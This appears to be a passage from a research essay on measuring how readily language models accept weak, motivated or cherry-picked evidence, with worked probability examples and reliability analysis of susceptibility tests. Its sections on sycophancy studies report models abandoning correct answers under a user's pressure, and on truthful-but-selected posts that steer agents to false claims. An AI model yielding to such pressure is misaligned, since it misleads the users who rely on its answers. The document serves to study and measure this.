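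## Reasons whose strength depends on the speaker or on what was left out

Some facts about a speaker should change how much a model believes what the speaker says. Suppose a guide tells a visitor that a bridge was built before 1900. Her statement is a fair reason to believe this if she is usually right about old buildings, but a poor one if she earns more when visitors think the bridge is old. Her words are the same in both cases, so a test based only on those words would fail to detect a model that believes her equally in both.

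The strength of a reason already reflects such facts. If the guide is right 70% of the time and has no stake in the answer, her statement has a strength of 2.33, the same as the 70% source's. Suppose instead that a commission leads her to say "before 1900" half the time, whatever she knows, and that she is honest the other half. She then says it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if the bridge is that old, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is not.

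| Guide | Statement | Strength | Credence in the statement, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commission | Before 1900 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Commission, half the time | Before 1900 | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| Commission, every time | Before 1900 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Commission, half the time | After 1900 | 2.33 | 0.70 |

The last row shows that a motive doesn't weaken everything a speaker says. The guide says "after 1900" only when she is being honest, so the statement keeps its full strength. A model that distrusted all paid speakers would get this case wrong.

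### Measuring the discount

To test whether a model makes the right allowance, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Write one statement and keep its wording fixed.
2. Change one fact about its origin, such as whether the guide earns a commission.
3. Work out how much that fact should reduce the strength of the statement.
4. Measure how far the model's log-odds move with and without the fact.
5. Repeat the test with a fact that should make no difference, such as the guide's name.

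In the example, the commission should reduce the reason's strength from 0.85 to 0.27 in log-odds, a discount of 0.58. If the model's log-odds move by 0.85 without the commission and 0.65 with it, its discount is 0.20, about a third of what it should be. If the model accepts the paid guide's claim in three-quarters of runs, its acceptance threshold is at most 0.27, but judging the reason by its text alone would put that limit at 0.85.

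The tester can calculate the discount only if the prompt states how often the motive changes what the speaker says. Otherwise, the tester must collect it from people or derive it from the model's own opinion of the speaker. Human judgements are useful for comparison but not always correct. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models obscure New Age statements from an earlier study, attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. People from 24 countries had rated the statements 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale when they were attributed to the scientist. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in 10 of 12 combinations of model and response format, and the two speakers about equally in the rest. When Guan wrote similar statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist higher in 10 of the 12. All the statements were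 meaningless by design, so neither speaker's word was much of a reason to believe them, and a model that matched the human ratings exactly would still have been wrong.

### Speakers with a motive

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, derived the discount from each model's own opinion of the speaker. They used a rational model from psychology in which a speaker weighs the listener's interests against her own:

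value of a recommendation to the speaker = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The higher the value, the more likely the speaker is to recommend the product. The listener works backwards from this, estimating how likely the speaker would be to recommend the product if it were good and if it were bad.

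A simplified case shows how this produces a discount. Suppose a product is worth +2 to the listener if it is good and −2 if it is bad, and the speaker earns 1 if the listener buys it. She recommends it with probability e^value/(1 + e^value) and otherwise stays silent. For a friend with a λ of 0.8, the recommendation has a value of 1.8 if the product is good and −1.4 if it is bad. She therefore recommends a good product with probability 0.86 and a bad one with probability 0.20, which gives her recommendation a strength of 4.3. For a stranger with a λ of 0.2, the values are 1.2 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.60, and the strength is only 1.3.

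In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues described recommendations in finance, property and medicine from sixteen speakers, one for each combination of four levels of closeness to the listener and four payments. Each language model rated how trustworthy the speakers were, how good the payments were for them, and how good the recommended option was. The researchers put the trustworthiness and payment ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language model's ratings of the option.

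The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three reasoning models did worse, at 0.72 for o3-mini, 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the advice itself but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. These models are one to two years old, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

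A high correlation shows that a model makes larger discounts where it should, but not that the discounts are large enough. A model whose discounts were all a tenth of the right size would still have a correlation of 1. A model that trusted a swindler and believed him to a matching degree would also score well, as it would under the standard used in BASIL.

Wu and colleagues then used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated the channel's trustworthiness, how much the channel gained from the deal, and the quality of the product. The correlations with the rational model were now between −0.01 and 0.19.

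The drop may exaggerate how much vigilance the models lost. In the written scenarios, a model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, which drew attention to their differences, but it judged each advert in a separate conversation. Every advert was also a paid promotion, so the motives probably varied less, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. The transcripts also described the products, and a model could reasonably respond to those descriptions. Adding or removing the sponsorship while keeping the transcript fixed would avoid these problems.

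Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The increase was significant in eight, though the highest correlation was still only 0.31. Lowering every rating by the same amount would leave a correlation unchanged, so the added sentence did more than make the models uniformly sceptical. The instruction to demand evidence, by contrast, mostly made models more reluctant to concede.

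The researchers suspected that long transcripts distracted the language models, and the rational model generally fit the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest. But 6 of the 24 correlations in that comparison are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Real ratings are very unlikely to produce such values by chance, which suggests that the fit failed in those cases.

### A good record on other questions

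A speaker's record is easier to quantify than a motive. In another of Guan's experiments, two people in a fictional village forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each model received the full log, then rated how likely claims were to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher models rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

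| Model | New river forecast | Hidden natural cause | Spiritual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

We can roughly calculate how large the difference should be for new river forecasts. If every level of accuracy was equally likely at the outset, the formula used earlier for coin tosses gives the better forecaster a 19/22 chance (86%) of being right next time and the worse one an 11/22 chance (50%). If both outcomes are also equally likely beforehand, the difference should be about 36 points, and Sonnet 4.5 came closest to this.

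GPT-5's 19-point difference may come from misreading the log rather than from trusting a good record too little. When asked how many forecasts the better forecaster got right, the model answered 14.25 on average instead of 18. A record of 14.25 out of 20 would justify a difference of about 19 points. Asking the model to recall the record therefore helps a tester distinguish misreading it from giving it too little weight.

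The other two columns concern claims unrelated to the forecasts. For example, a forecaster might blame a recurring fever on conditions in the goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground. Five of the models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 more points on natural causes but almost no extra points on spiritual ones.

Spiritual claims may have gained little because their scores started so low, between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them. To test this, Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe spirits exist, which raised the starting scores to between 26 and 63. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the better record still added only 5 to 9 points to spiritual claims, compared with 25 or 26 to natural ones. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen, so Qwen's original result could have been due to the low starting scores.

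It is debatable whether her forecasting record should have counted as evidence about the fever at all. Someone who forecasts well for 20 weeks may be careful and honest in general, or may know the valley well, and either would be a reason to listen to her about other local matters. But her skill may be specific to the river. Guan cites research showing that children don't readily extend a person's expertise from one field to another.

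In some runs, the better forecaster explained that she read a marked post in the water. That skill would not help her diagnose a fever, yet Haiku, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen still rated her natural explanations 19 to 26 points above her rival's. GPT-5's difference fell from 20 points to 11.5, which is more sensible. When she credited a river spirit instead of the post, all six models gave her less of an advantage on natural causes. That seems reasonable, because someone who is wrong about why she succeeds may be a poor judge of causes. In Haiku and Qwen, though, crediting an unexplained intuition reduced her advantage at least as much, so these models may have been reacting to the lack of a checkable method rather than to the spirit.

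The cause of the fever is never given in the story, so a tester can't use it to determine how much the river record should count. A tester can fix this by stating how accuracy about the river relates to accuracy about illness. Suppose the prompt says that villagers with an excellent river record are right about yes-or-no questions of illness 70% of the time, and those with an average record 50% of the time. If the model's confidence in a claim starts at 50%, the better forecaster's endorsement should raise it by 20 percentage points more than her rival's would. A model that raises it by 30 points more is giving the record too much weight.

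### Taking politicians at their word

People often make public statements as negotiating moves, whether or not they intend to follow through. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes three forecasts in which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have overlooked this. The model had access only to material from before the events.

- In October 2025, Donald Trump cut off diplomatic contact with Venezuela. Opus gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. Trump phoned Nicolás Maduro in November, and both men confirmed it.
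- A Nigerian lecturers' union on a two-week warning strike said that the next phase would be total, with "no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of a full strike, which never happened.
- The speaker of Lebanon's parliament said that a US-led initiative for talks with Israel had collapsed. Opus gave a 3% chance that the two countries would announce direct negotiations by the end of the year, and they did so in December.

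A union that hopes to avoid a strike has a similar reason to sound determined as one that means to strike, so the strength of the union's threat as evidence is probably not far above 1. Opus still listed the quoted threat as its first piece of evidence. It had also found the union's statement that it would meet later to decide when to begin the strike, but gave that little weight. In the Venezuelan case, Opus relied on Trump's announcement even though it mentioned his history of abrupt reversals.

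These cases show that the error can happen and how it enters the reasoning, but not how often it happens. They come from the 1,417 questions that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) assembled for *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Any good forecaster would get some of these questions badly wrong. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 would happen, and those 20 forecasts would look foolish afterwards. Knowing how the story ended also makes it easy to pick out the telling detail in an article.

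To measure how often speakers reverse firm public declarations, a tester would collect every question that depended on one, including those where the speaker kept to it. Suppose there were 80 such questions, and the model gave reversals an average probability of 15%. If 12 speakers (15%) reversed themselves, the model's forecasts were right on average, and the famous misses were bad luck. If 32 (40%) did, the model was far too trusting.

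FutureSearch argues that people are clearly better at this, because its expert reviewers identified missed negotiating tactics as one of the main faults in the agents' strategic reasoning. But it gives no human forecasts for the same questions, and people who can find a fault in a forecast might not make a better one themselves. Its article on AI self-awareness compares Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with FutureSearch's best forecasting agent. The agent was more accurate than the three models and more often imagined how its forecast could turn out wrong, but FutureSearch doesn't know whether that habit made it more accurate.

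### True posts that support a false conclusion

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which true facts to pass on. Suppose an archive holds 20 documents about the bridge. Each independently points to a date before 1900 with probability 0.7 if that is correct and 0.3 if it isn't. If a visitor draws four at random and all four point to a date before 1900, their combined strength is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.97.

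Suppose somebody searches the archive for four documents that favour the earlier date and shows only those. The archive will almost certainly contain four if the bridge is old, but it will still contain at least four 89% of the time if the bridge is modern. The strength of the selection is about 1/0.89, or 1.12, so the credence should rise only to 0.53. Checking the documents one by one would find nothing wrong, because all four are genuine.

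In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to selected posts. They took 1,090 false or unverified claims from Twitter discussions of six events, including the 2014 Sydney siege and the 2015 Germanwings crash. For each claim, 14 models read a feed of posts that were consistent with the factual record but did not establish the claim. Each model first interpreted the feed without seeing the claim, then judged whether the feed supported the claim. Each model did this five times per claim.

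Twelve of the 14 models accepted the claims in more than 65% of runs. Rates ranged from 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92% for Claude 3 Haiku. None of the models is a current flagship. In one case, the posts reported hostages in a Sydney café and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages, though the posts didn't show that all 13 were hostages.

The feed caused most of the acceptance, at least in the three open models that Hu and colleagues tested with and without it. On a smaller set of 158 claims, these models answered "true" 57 to 89% of the time with the feed and 6 to 20% without it. But "supported" is ambiguous. A count of 13 does make 13 hostages more likely, so a model could reasonably say that the feed supports the claim without regarding it as established. The main test allowed only "true" or "false", so the models could not express this difference.

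Combining several runs did not solve the problem. A majority vote of five runs accepted 60 to 75% of the claims, depending on the model family. A separate judge model that was given the feed and all five reports accepted 58 to 70%. All five runs had read the same posts, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

Acceptance also varied with the length of the feed for GPT-4.1-mini on one event. It was highest for feeds of intermediate length and lower for the longest, which had 16 to 20 posts. The content differed between lengths, so the number of posts may not be the cause. In any case, more posts should not always be more convincing. In the archive example, ten selected documents would have a strength of about 20, because an archive about a modern bridge rarely contains that many favourable ones. If the archive held thousands of documents, finding ten would be almost no evidence.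 A model needs some idea of how much material a selection came from to judge it properly.

A post's effect also depended on what appeared with it. Hu and colleagues found the post in each feed that, by itself, most increased a model's belief in the claim. Removing that post lowered belief much more than removing another at random, but adding it to ordinary reports of the same event made no clear difference on average.

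### Restoring what was left out

Hu and colleagues never gave the models the omitted facts, so their results can't show whether a model would recover after seeing them. A tester could compare five conditions for the archive. Suppose the bridge is modern, and 6 of the 20 documents favour the earlier date while the other 14 favour the later one.

| What the model sees | Warranted credence in the earlier date |
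|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.50 |
| Four favourable documents, with no hint of how they were chosen | Depends on how likely selection is |
| The same four, with a note that somebody searched all 20 for them | 0.53 |
| The same four with 16 irrelevant documents | Same as for the four without a note |
| All 20 documents | About 0.001 |

In the second row, a model that takes the documents for a random sample should reach 0.97, so accepting the claim there is not necessarily an error. In the third row, a credence near 0.97 is an error, because the model has the note and still hasn't allowed for the selection. The irrelevant documents show how much of any change in the last row comes from the extra text rather than the omitted facts. If the model rejects the claim only when it sees all 20 documents, it can weigh the evidence but doesn't allow for what is missing. If it accepts the claim even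 then, the omission was not the main problem.

The tester also needs archives about old bridges, where the full set supports the earlier date, so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything. Hu and colleagues, for example, proposed a remedy that warned models when no single post established the claim, told them to answer "uncertain" if the posts only made it plausible, and added that answer to the options. The share of correct decisions rose by 6 to 29 percentage points across four open models and two versions of the test. But 158 of the 238 claims were rumours, and withholding acceptance counted as correct for all of them, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. With the warning, the four models scored 68 to 77% in the version where they did best, so much of the improvement could have come from accepting fewer claims.

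## Testing whether susceptibility is a consistent disposition

A model may accept weak reasons readily when the claims are about bridges and resist them when the claims are about medicines. Its evidence gap on the bridge claims would then describe its behaviour on that test, not a general tendency. If susceptibility is a disposition, it persists across topics, wordings, settings and occasions, which leads to three predictions:

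- Models keep roughly the same order, from most to least susceptible, when the topic, wording, kind of reason or speaker changes.
- They keep that order when the tester repeats the test later.
- A model's score predicts what it does in a new task that played no part in calculating the score.

The first two predictions concern the order of the models because the overall size of the gaps can change for reasons that aren't specific to any one model. For example, if medical claims are harder for every model to defend, every model's gap will be larger on them.

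### A stable average and a tendency in each case

Suppose model A's evidence gap averages 6 decibans over fifty topics and model B's averages 4, and fifty new topics give the same averages. A's gap on a single topic might still be anywhere from 1 to 11 decibans, and B might have the larger gap on more than a quarter of the topics. Someone who uses a model for many purposes can therefore rely on the average, but for questions about medicines alone, a user needs the result for medicines.

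Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In the 1950s, Carl Hovland and Irving Janis investigated whether some people are easier to persuade than others whatever the subject, and their group found a modest tendency of this kind. In 1968, Walter Mischel challenged broad personality traits in general. He argued that a person's behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in another only weakly, with correlations that seldom exceed about 0.3. Defenders of traits replied that averages are much more consistent than single acts. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of r, the averages over two separate sets of n situations have this correlation:

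correlation of averages = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between single situations (r) is 0.3 and each set has 20 situations, the averages of the two sets correlate at about 0.90. A trait that is almost useless for predicting a single act can therefore still predict the average of many acts well.

People's self-reported persuadability also only weakly predicts whether they follow an AI advisor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions about science and logic, received advice on some of them from a language model, and then filled in a questionnaire about how easily they are persuaded. Across three experiments, each additional standard deviation on the questionnaire was associated with a 3.9 percentage point increase in the advisor's success rate, but the link was weak and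 inconsistent within single experiments. The advisor's record mattered far more in one experiment, where students learned after each conversation whether the advisor had been right. They later followed a consistently correct advisor 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Because students completed the questionnaire last, their experience with the advisor may have influenced their answers.

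### Splitting the variance

To find out how much of a score belongs to the model, a tester can use a method from educational testing called generalizability theory:

1. Draw topics and wordings from a larger pool, ideally at random.
2. Test every model on every combination of topic and wording, and calculate a score for each combination.
3. Split the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts.
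4. Use those parts to calculate how reliable the models' averages are.

Suppose the score is the evidence gap in decibans and the split gives these invented values:

| Part | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | Differences between models that hold across topics and wordings |
| Model by topic | 6 | Some models are unusually susceptible on particular topics |
| Model by wording | 3 | Some models are unusually susceptible to particular wordings |
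| Residual | 12 | Combinations of all three, and chance |

Topics and wordings also have effects that every model shares, but these leave the order of the models unchanged. For comparing models, the formula is

reliability = model / (model + model by topic / topics + model by wording / wordings + residual / (topics × wordings))

With one topic and one wording, the reliability is 4/(4 + 6 + 3 + 12), or 0.16. With ten topics and five wordings, it is 4/(4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.24), or about 0.74. The denominator in the second case, 5.44, is the variance that the models' averages would show. Subtracting the 1.44 that is unrelated to lasting differences between models leaves the model variance of 4.

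Reliability is the correlation we would expect between the models' scores on this test and their scores on another test of the same size with new topics and wordings. If all the variation follows a bell curve, reliability also determines how often the test would rank two randomly chosen models correctly, compared with half the time by chance.

| Topics | Wordings | Combinations per model | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
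|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 63% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.54 | 76% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.74 | 83% |

The last three designs need the same amount of testing, but the one that varies both topics and wordings is the most reliable. A tester can use the formula to choose a design after a small pilot. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a formula of the same form to work out whether an audit of the brands that models recommend needs more repeats or more models.

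Repeating a single conversation helps less. If the whole residual were chance, endless repetition of one topic and one wording would raise the reliability from 0.16 to at most about 0.31. If the residual came entirely from particular combinations of model, topic and wording, repetition wouldn't raise it at all. With only one score per combination, a tester can't separate chance from the effects of these combinations, so *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, treats them as a single residual. Scoring each combination twice would separate them.

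With a reliability of 0.16, the tester can describe how each model behaved on that topic with that wording, but can say hardly anything about which model is more susceptible in general. With a reliability of 0.74, the tester can compare models' averages over similar topics and wordings if the difference is large enough. Each average is typically off by 1.2 decibans, the square root of 1.44, so the difference between two models has a 95% margin of about 3.3 decibans. Even if the tester knew that two models' true averages were 2 decibans apart, as in the example of A and B, single topics would be hard to predict, because the models' order reverses on about 28% of them.

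Certifying that a model's gap is below some limit is harder than comparing models, because topic and wording effects shared by all models now count as error. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017), which examined a test of teachers' knowledge, reports a separate coefficient for absolute scores for this reason. Suppose these shared effects have a variance of 5 across topics and 10 across wordings. With ten topics and five wordings, they add 0.5 and 2 to the coefficient's denominator, and the coefficient falls from 0.74 to about 0.50.

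A test can also look more reliable than it is if all its items share a feature. Suppose every reason in the test is a source with a stated accuracy, and 2.5 of the model variance of 4 comes from how models respond to that kind of reason. Only the other 1.5 reflects differences between models that would remain if the reasons were anecdotes or clinical trials. The reliability across kinds of reason is therefore 1.5/5.44, or 0.28, but the calculation uses the full variance of 4 and gives 0.74.

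The evidence gap has a further difficulty because it is a difference between two thresholds. If both thresholds vary equally between models, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability of the thresholds − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If the two thresholds have an average reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.6, the gap between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtracting one threshold from the other removes much of what they have in common but keeps the errors of both. A tester should therefore calculate reliability for the gap itself.

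*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to the safety scores of five models on four benchmarks, one of them for sycophancy, under four scaffolds (programs that organise a model's work on a task). Differences in how particular models did on particular benchmarks made up about 59% of the variance. The reliability was 0.25, and was projected to rise to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. The benchmarks measure different aspects of safety, so we would expect less consistency between them than between topics in a test of susceptibility. The 95% interval for the reliability ran from 0 to 0.88, because five models are too few to show how much models differ. With so few models, it makes sense to repeat the analysis leaving out each one in turn, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) did, to see whether the result depends on one of them.

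### Twelve ways to contradict a model

The wording of a challenge can change a score by tens of points. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose factual questions that a model answered correctly in two phrasings. A scripted user then rejected the model's answer in favour of a particular wrong one. Two people each wrote six versions of this message before seeing any responses, and the researchers compared these with their own standard version. The table shows the change in the share of questions on which the model adopted the wrong answer.

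| Model | Questions | Average change from the standard wording | Range across the 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13 points | −22 to +8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22 points | −35 to −8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 23 | −29 points | −44 to −4 |

All three models yielded less often on average to the new wordings than to the standard version, whichever of the two people wrote them, so the standard version must have been unusually effective. Using it alone would have overstated how susceptible all three models are. This mainly affects absolute scores, since an effect that every model shares doesn't change their ranking.

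The effect was 16 points larger for the DeepSeek model than for Qwen, however. If the DeepSeek model's rate of yielding had been 10 points higher than Qwen's with the standard wording, it would have been about 6 points lower on average with the other twelve. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because each model had its own set. The sets were also small enough that one question changes a rate by 3 to 4 points, so part of the range across wordings may not recur with other questions.

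In their main test, Dutta and colleagues pressed models for up to four turns to accept a wrong answer, then checked whether the models that adopted it kept it. Adoption rates were similar, at 93% of questions for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 96% for Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers asked for the answer again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model gave the correct one every time, while Llama did so in only 8% of cases. A rerun on audited questions gave 100% and 29%. The models answered different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A model's readiness to accept a claim may therefore be a poor predictor of how long the acceptance will last, so the two need separate tests of consistency.

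### Whether models keep their order

The same study offers some evidence that the ranking of models is fairly stable. The adoption rates of all eight models in the main test and the audited rerun have a rank correlation of about 0.87. In both runs, the 8B DeepSeek model and Qwen 3.5 9B were the most resistant, and larger Qwen models resisted better than smaller ones. This is a mild test, because 238 of the 300 questions in the rerun also appeared in the main test, and the user applied the same sequence of pressure in both.

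Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of reason given to three models, using five tactics that included appeals to authority, logic and evidence. They asked each model for its view on a controversial claim, such as that research into geoengineering is too risky, then gave it an argument for the opposite view. They asked for its view again after eight unrelated questions, and counted how often the model had switched and stayed switched.

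| Model | With no tactic | With each of the five tactics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 87% | 66 to 81% | −21 to −6 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63 to 69% | +12 to +18 points |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 33% | 42 to 46% | +9 to +13 points |

By raw switching rate, Llama was the most susceptible model for four of the five tactics and trailed GPT-4.1 nano by half a point on the fifth. Mistral came last on all five. But Llama switched even more often when the researchers used no tactic. Subtracting each model's no-tactic rate puts GPT-4.1 nano first for every tactic, Mistral second and Llama last. The raw ranking mostly reflects how readily a model's stated view changes, while the adjusted ranking reflects how much a persuasive tactic adds. Both rankings are consistent across tactics, so consistency alone doesn't show which of these a tester has measured.

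The best evidence that susceptibility is a consistent disposition in current models comes from tests that change the speaker. Shapira and colleagues found that models that yielded more to users also yielded more to other sources. Dong and colleagues estimated each model's sensitivity to evidence separately from two random halves of their questions. The two estimates agreed closely, though both halves contained the same kind of question about tools.

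Differences across domains and phrasings count against a consistent disposition. Models in the study by Kawada and Kellis adopted nearly every false solution offered for logic puzzles, while Gemma-4-31B adopted fewer than half of the wrong suggestions on physics and biology problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

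There is reasonable evidence that some models concede more readily than others within one kind of task, regardless of who is speaking. There is much less evidence that this ranking holds across subjects. Most of these results also concern only how often a model concedes, so testing susceptibility to weak reasons in particular would require the full set of reasons, from worthless to strong, in every subject.

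### From answers to actions

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether susceptibility predicts behaviour in a later task. After the persuasive conversation, an AI agent did a task unrelated to the claim, either writing code or researching a topic on the web. The agent also did the same tasks after a neutral conversation of the same form. After persuasion, it visited more pages during web research and took 96 seconds on average, compared with 61 after the neutral conversation.

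The researchers then checked whether these changes were larger when the agent had been easier to persuade. They found no reliable link on any of 12 measures of behaviour, with p-values from 0.083 to 0.854. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance if none existed, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

This result is weaker evidence about a disposition than it first appears. The study compared pairings of a persona with a tactic, mostly in GPT-4.1 nano, so it couldn't show whether more susceptible models behave differently from less susceptible ones. The agent also had no occasion to use the claim in the later tasks. An agent that has accepted an argument about geoengineering has no obvious reason to open more web pages about quitting smoking. Web activity rose about as much in runs where the agent kept its original view, which suggests that something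 in the conversation other than a change of view caused the increase.

A closer test would give an agent a claim that matters to its task. For example, an agent that orders building materials might read in an anonymous comment that one supplier has closed. A model with a low acceptance threshold should remove the supplier from its list more often than one with a high threshold. The tester would also need runs in which a reliable source reports the closure, because otherwise an agent that never removes a supplier would look cautious.

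Even then, scores based on answers may not predict actions, as Llama 3.3 70B's contrasting results in the two studies by Basta and colleagues suggest. Only the customer-support task gave the model a note to check, so a score from questions without such a note would probably better predict behavior in tasks where the agent also has nothing to check.

### What reliability does not prove

Unreliable scores can hide a real link between susceptibility and behaviour. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, gives the standard limit:

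highest observable correlation = √reliability

A test with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above about 0.63 with a behaviour, even if the behaviour is measured without error. For the invented test of susceptibility, the highest possible correlation is 0.40 with one topic and one wording, and 0.86 with ten topics and five wordings. Errors in measuring the behaviour lower these limits. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, the standard deviation of a behaviour was often larger than its average, so a weak correlation would have been hard to detect.

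High reliability doesn't prove that a test measures what its name suggests. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time without showing the water's temperature. A susceptibility test could have the same problem if it asks for a yes or a no and some models have a habit of saying yes. Those models would accept more claims on every topic and with every wording, so the test would show a reliable difference between models that has nothing to do with evidence. Lin describes this habit in personality questionnaires, where models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Reversing the claim exposes the habit, and including worthless reasons would too.

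In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people, and checked whether the scores were reliable and meaningful. When the researchers reworded the questions, most models answered about as consistently as people do. The models were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed, and Qwen 2.5 7B then gave the same answer to only 19% of the questions about sexism. The scores were related to one another much as they are in people. For instance, models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (a correlation of 0.47).

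The researchers then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in ordinary tasks. For sexism, they counted gender stereotypes in reference letters. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods recommended to Black and white users who were moving house. For moral values, they examined the models' advice on everyday dilemmas. The correlations between score and behaviour were weakly positive at best and sometimes negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with words such as "warm" and "generous".

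With 16 or 17 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 before we can distinguish it from zero, so the negative correlations and the 0.47 between the two questionnaires are uncertain. The study still gives good reason to doubt that the scores strongly predict behaviour, since a strong positive relationship would probably have shown up.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about a sensitive opinion triggers caution that a developer has trained into the model, while a request for a letter does not. Similarly, a model might say when asked directly that one anonymous comment isn't enough to establish a claim, then repeat the claim as fact in a summary. To show that a score measures susceptibility, a tester needs evidence from tasks that resemble actual use and evidence that the score rises when a model becomes more susceptible. The tester could check the latter by training copies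 of a model to accept weaker reasons and seeing whether their measured acceptance threshold falls.

### Which individual the score belongs to

All these calculations treat a model as one individual, like a person taking a test, so more runs don't add individuals. Lin warns against analysing 1,000 responses from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants, because they show precisely how that model behaves but not how models differ.

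It is also unclear where one individual ends and another begins. A model's weights may stay the same while a developer changes the system prompt (its standing instructions), assigns it a persona, or changes how much it reasons before answering. Any of these can affect susceptibility:

- **System prompt.** The instruction to demand evidence that Basta and colleagues tested reversed the order of Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3B when wrong users claimed expertise.
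- **Reasoning.** Gemma-4-31B adopted about half as many wrong suggestions when it worked at length. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* left extended reasoning on for every model, because turning it off would have made one model unusable and impaired another.
- **Persona.** Jeong and colleagues found that susceptibility varied between personas given to the same model. Lin reports a case where GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, though instructions to play a character could shift them.

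A tester can treat the score as describing the whole configuration and report each setting, which is the safest choice when a company wants to know about one product. To make a claim about the weights, the tester has to vary the settings too and treat them like topics and wordings. If the invented test used one system prompt and the model-by-prompt variance were 8, then 8 would be added to the denominator, and the reliability would fall from 0.74 to 4/13.44, or 0.30. With eight system prompts, the added term would be only 1, and the reliability would be 0.62.

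Some researchers treat one model as a population of individuals by giving it many personas. Jung and colleagues point out that the results may depend on which personas the researchers chose, and that nobody has established which differences between personas should count as differences between individuals. If some personas were gullible and others sceptical, susceptibility would vary widely between these "individuals", but the variation would mostly reflect how well the model follows instructions to play a part.

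Even the software that runs a model can affect test results. Dutta and colleagues repeated 276 requests three times each and got identical responses every time. But when they reran an earlier test of Llama 3.2 3B after correcting technical details of the set-up, the model answered correctly after adopting a wrong answer in 16 of 46 cases, up from 7. Identical responses within one session are therefore weak evidence of consistency between occasions. Lin notes that turning off randomness in word choice makes responses more repeatable, but that models may behave differently in ordinary use, where this randomness is usually on.

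A new version of a model needs a new test because further training can change how it responds to evidence, and companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. The simplest approach is to run the old and new versions side by side, using the same topics and wordings but newly invented names in case the earlier claims have entered the training data. If the company has withdrawn the old version, the tester can compare the new one only with the old scores, and a change in the set-up could be mistaken for a change in the model. Rerunning part of the old test on an open model whose weights haven't changed helps reveal whether the set-up has changed.

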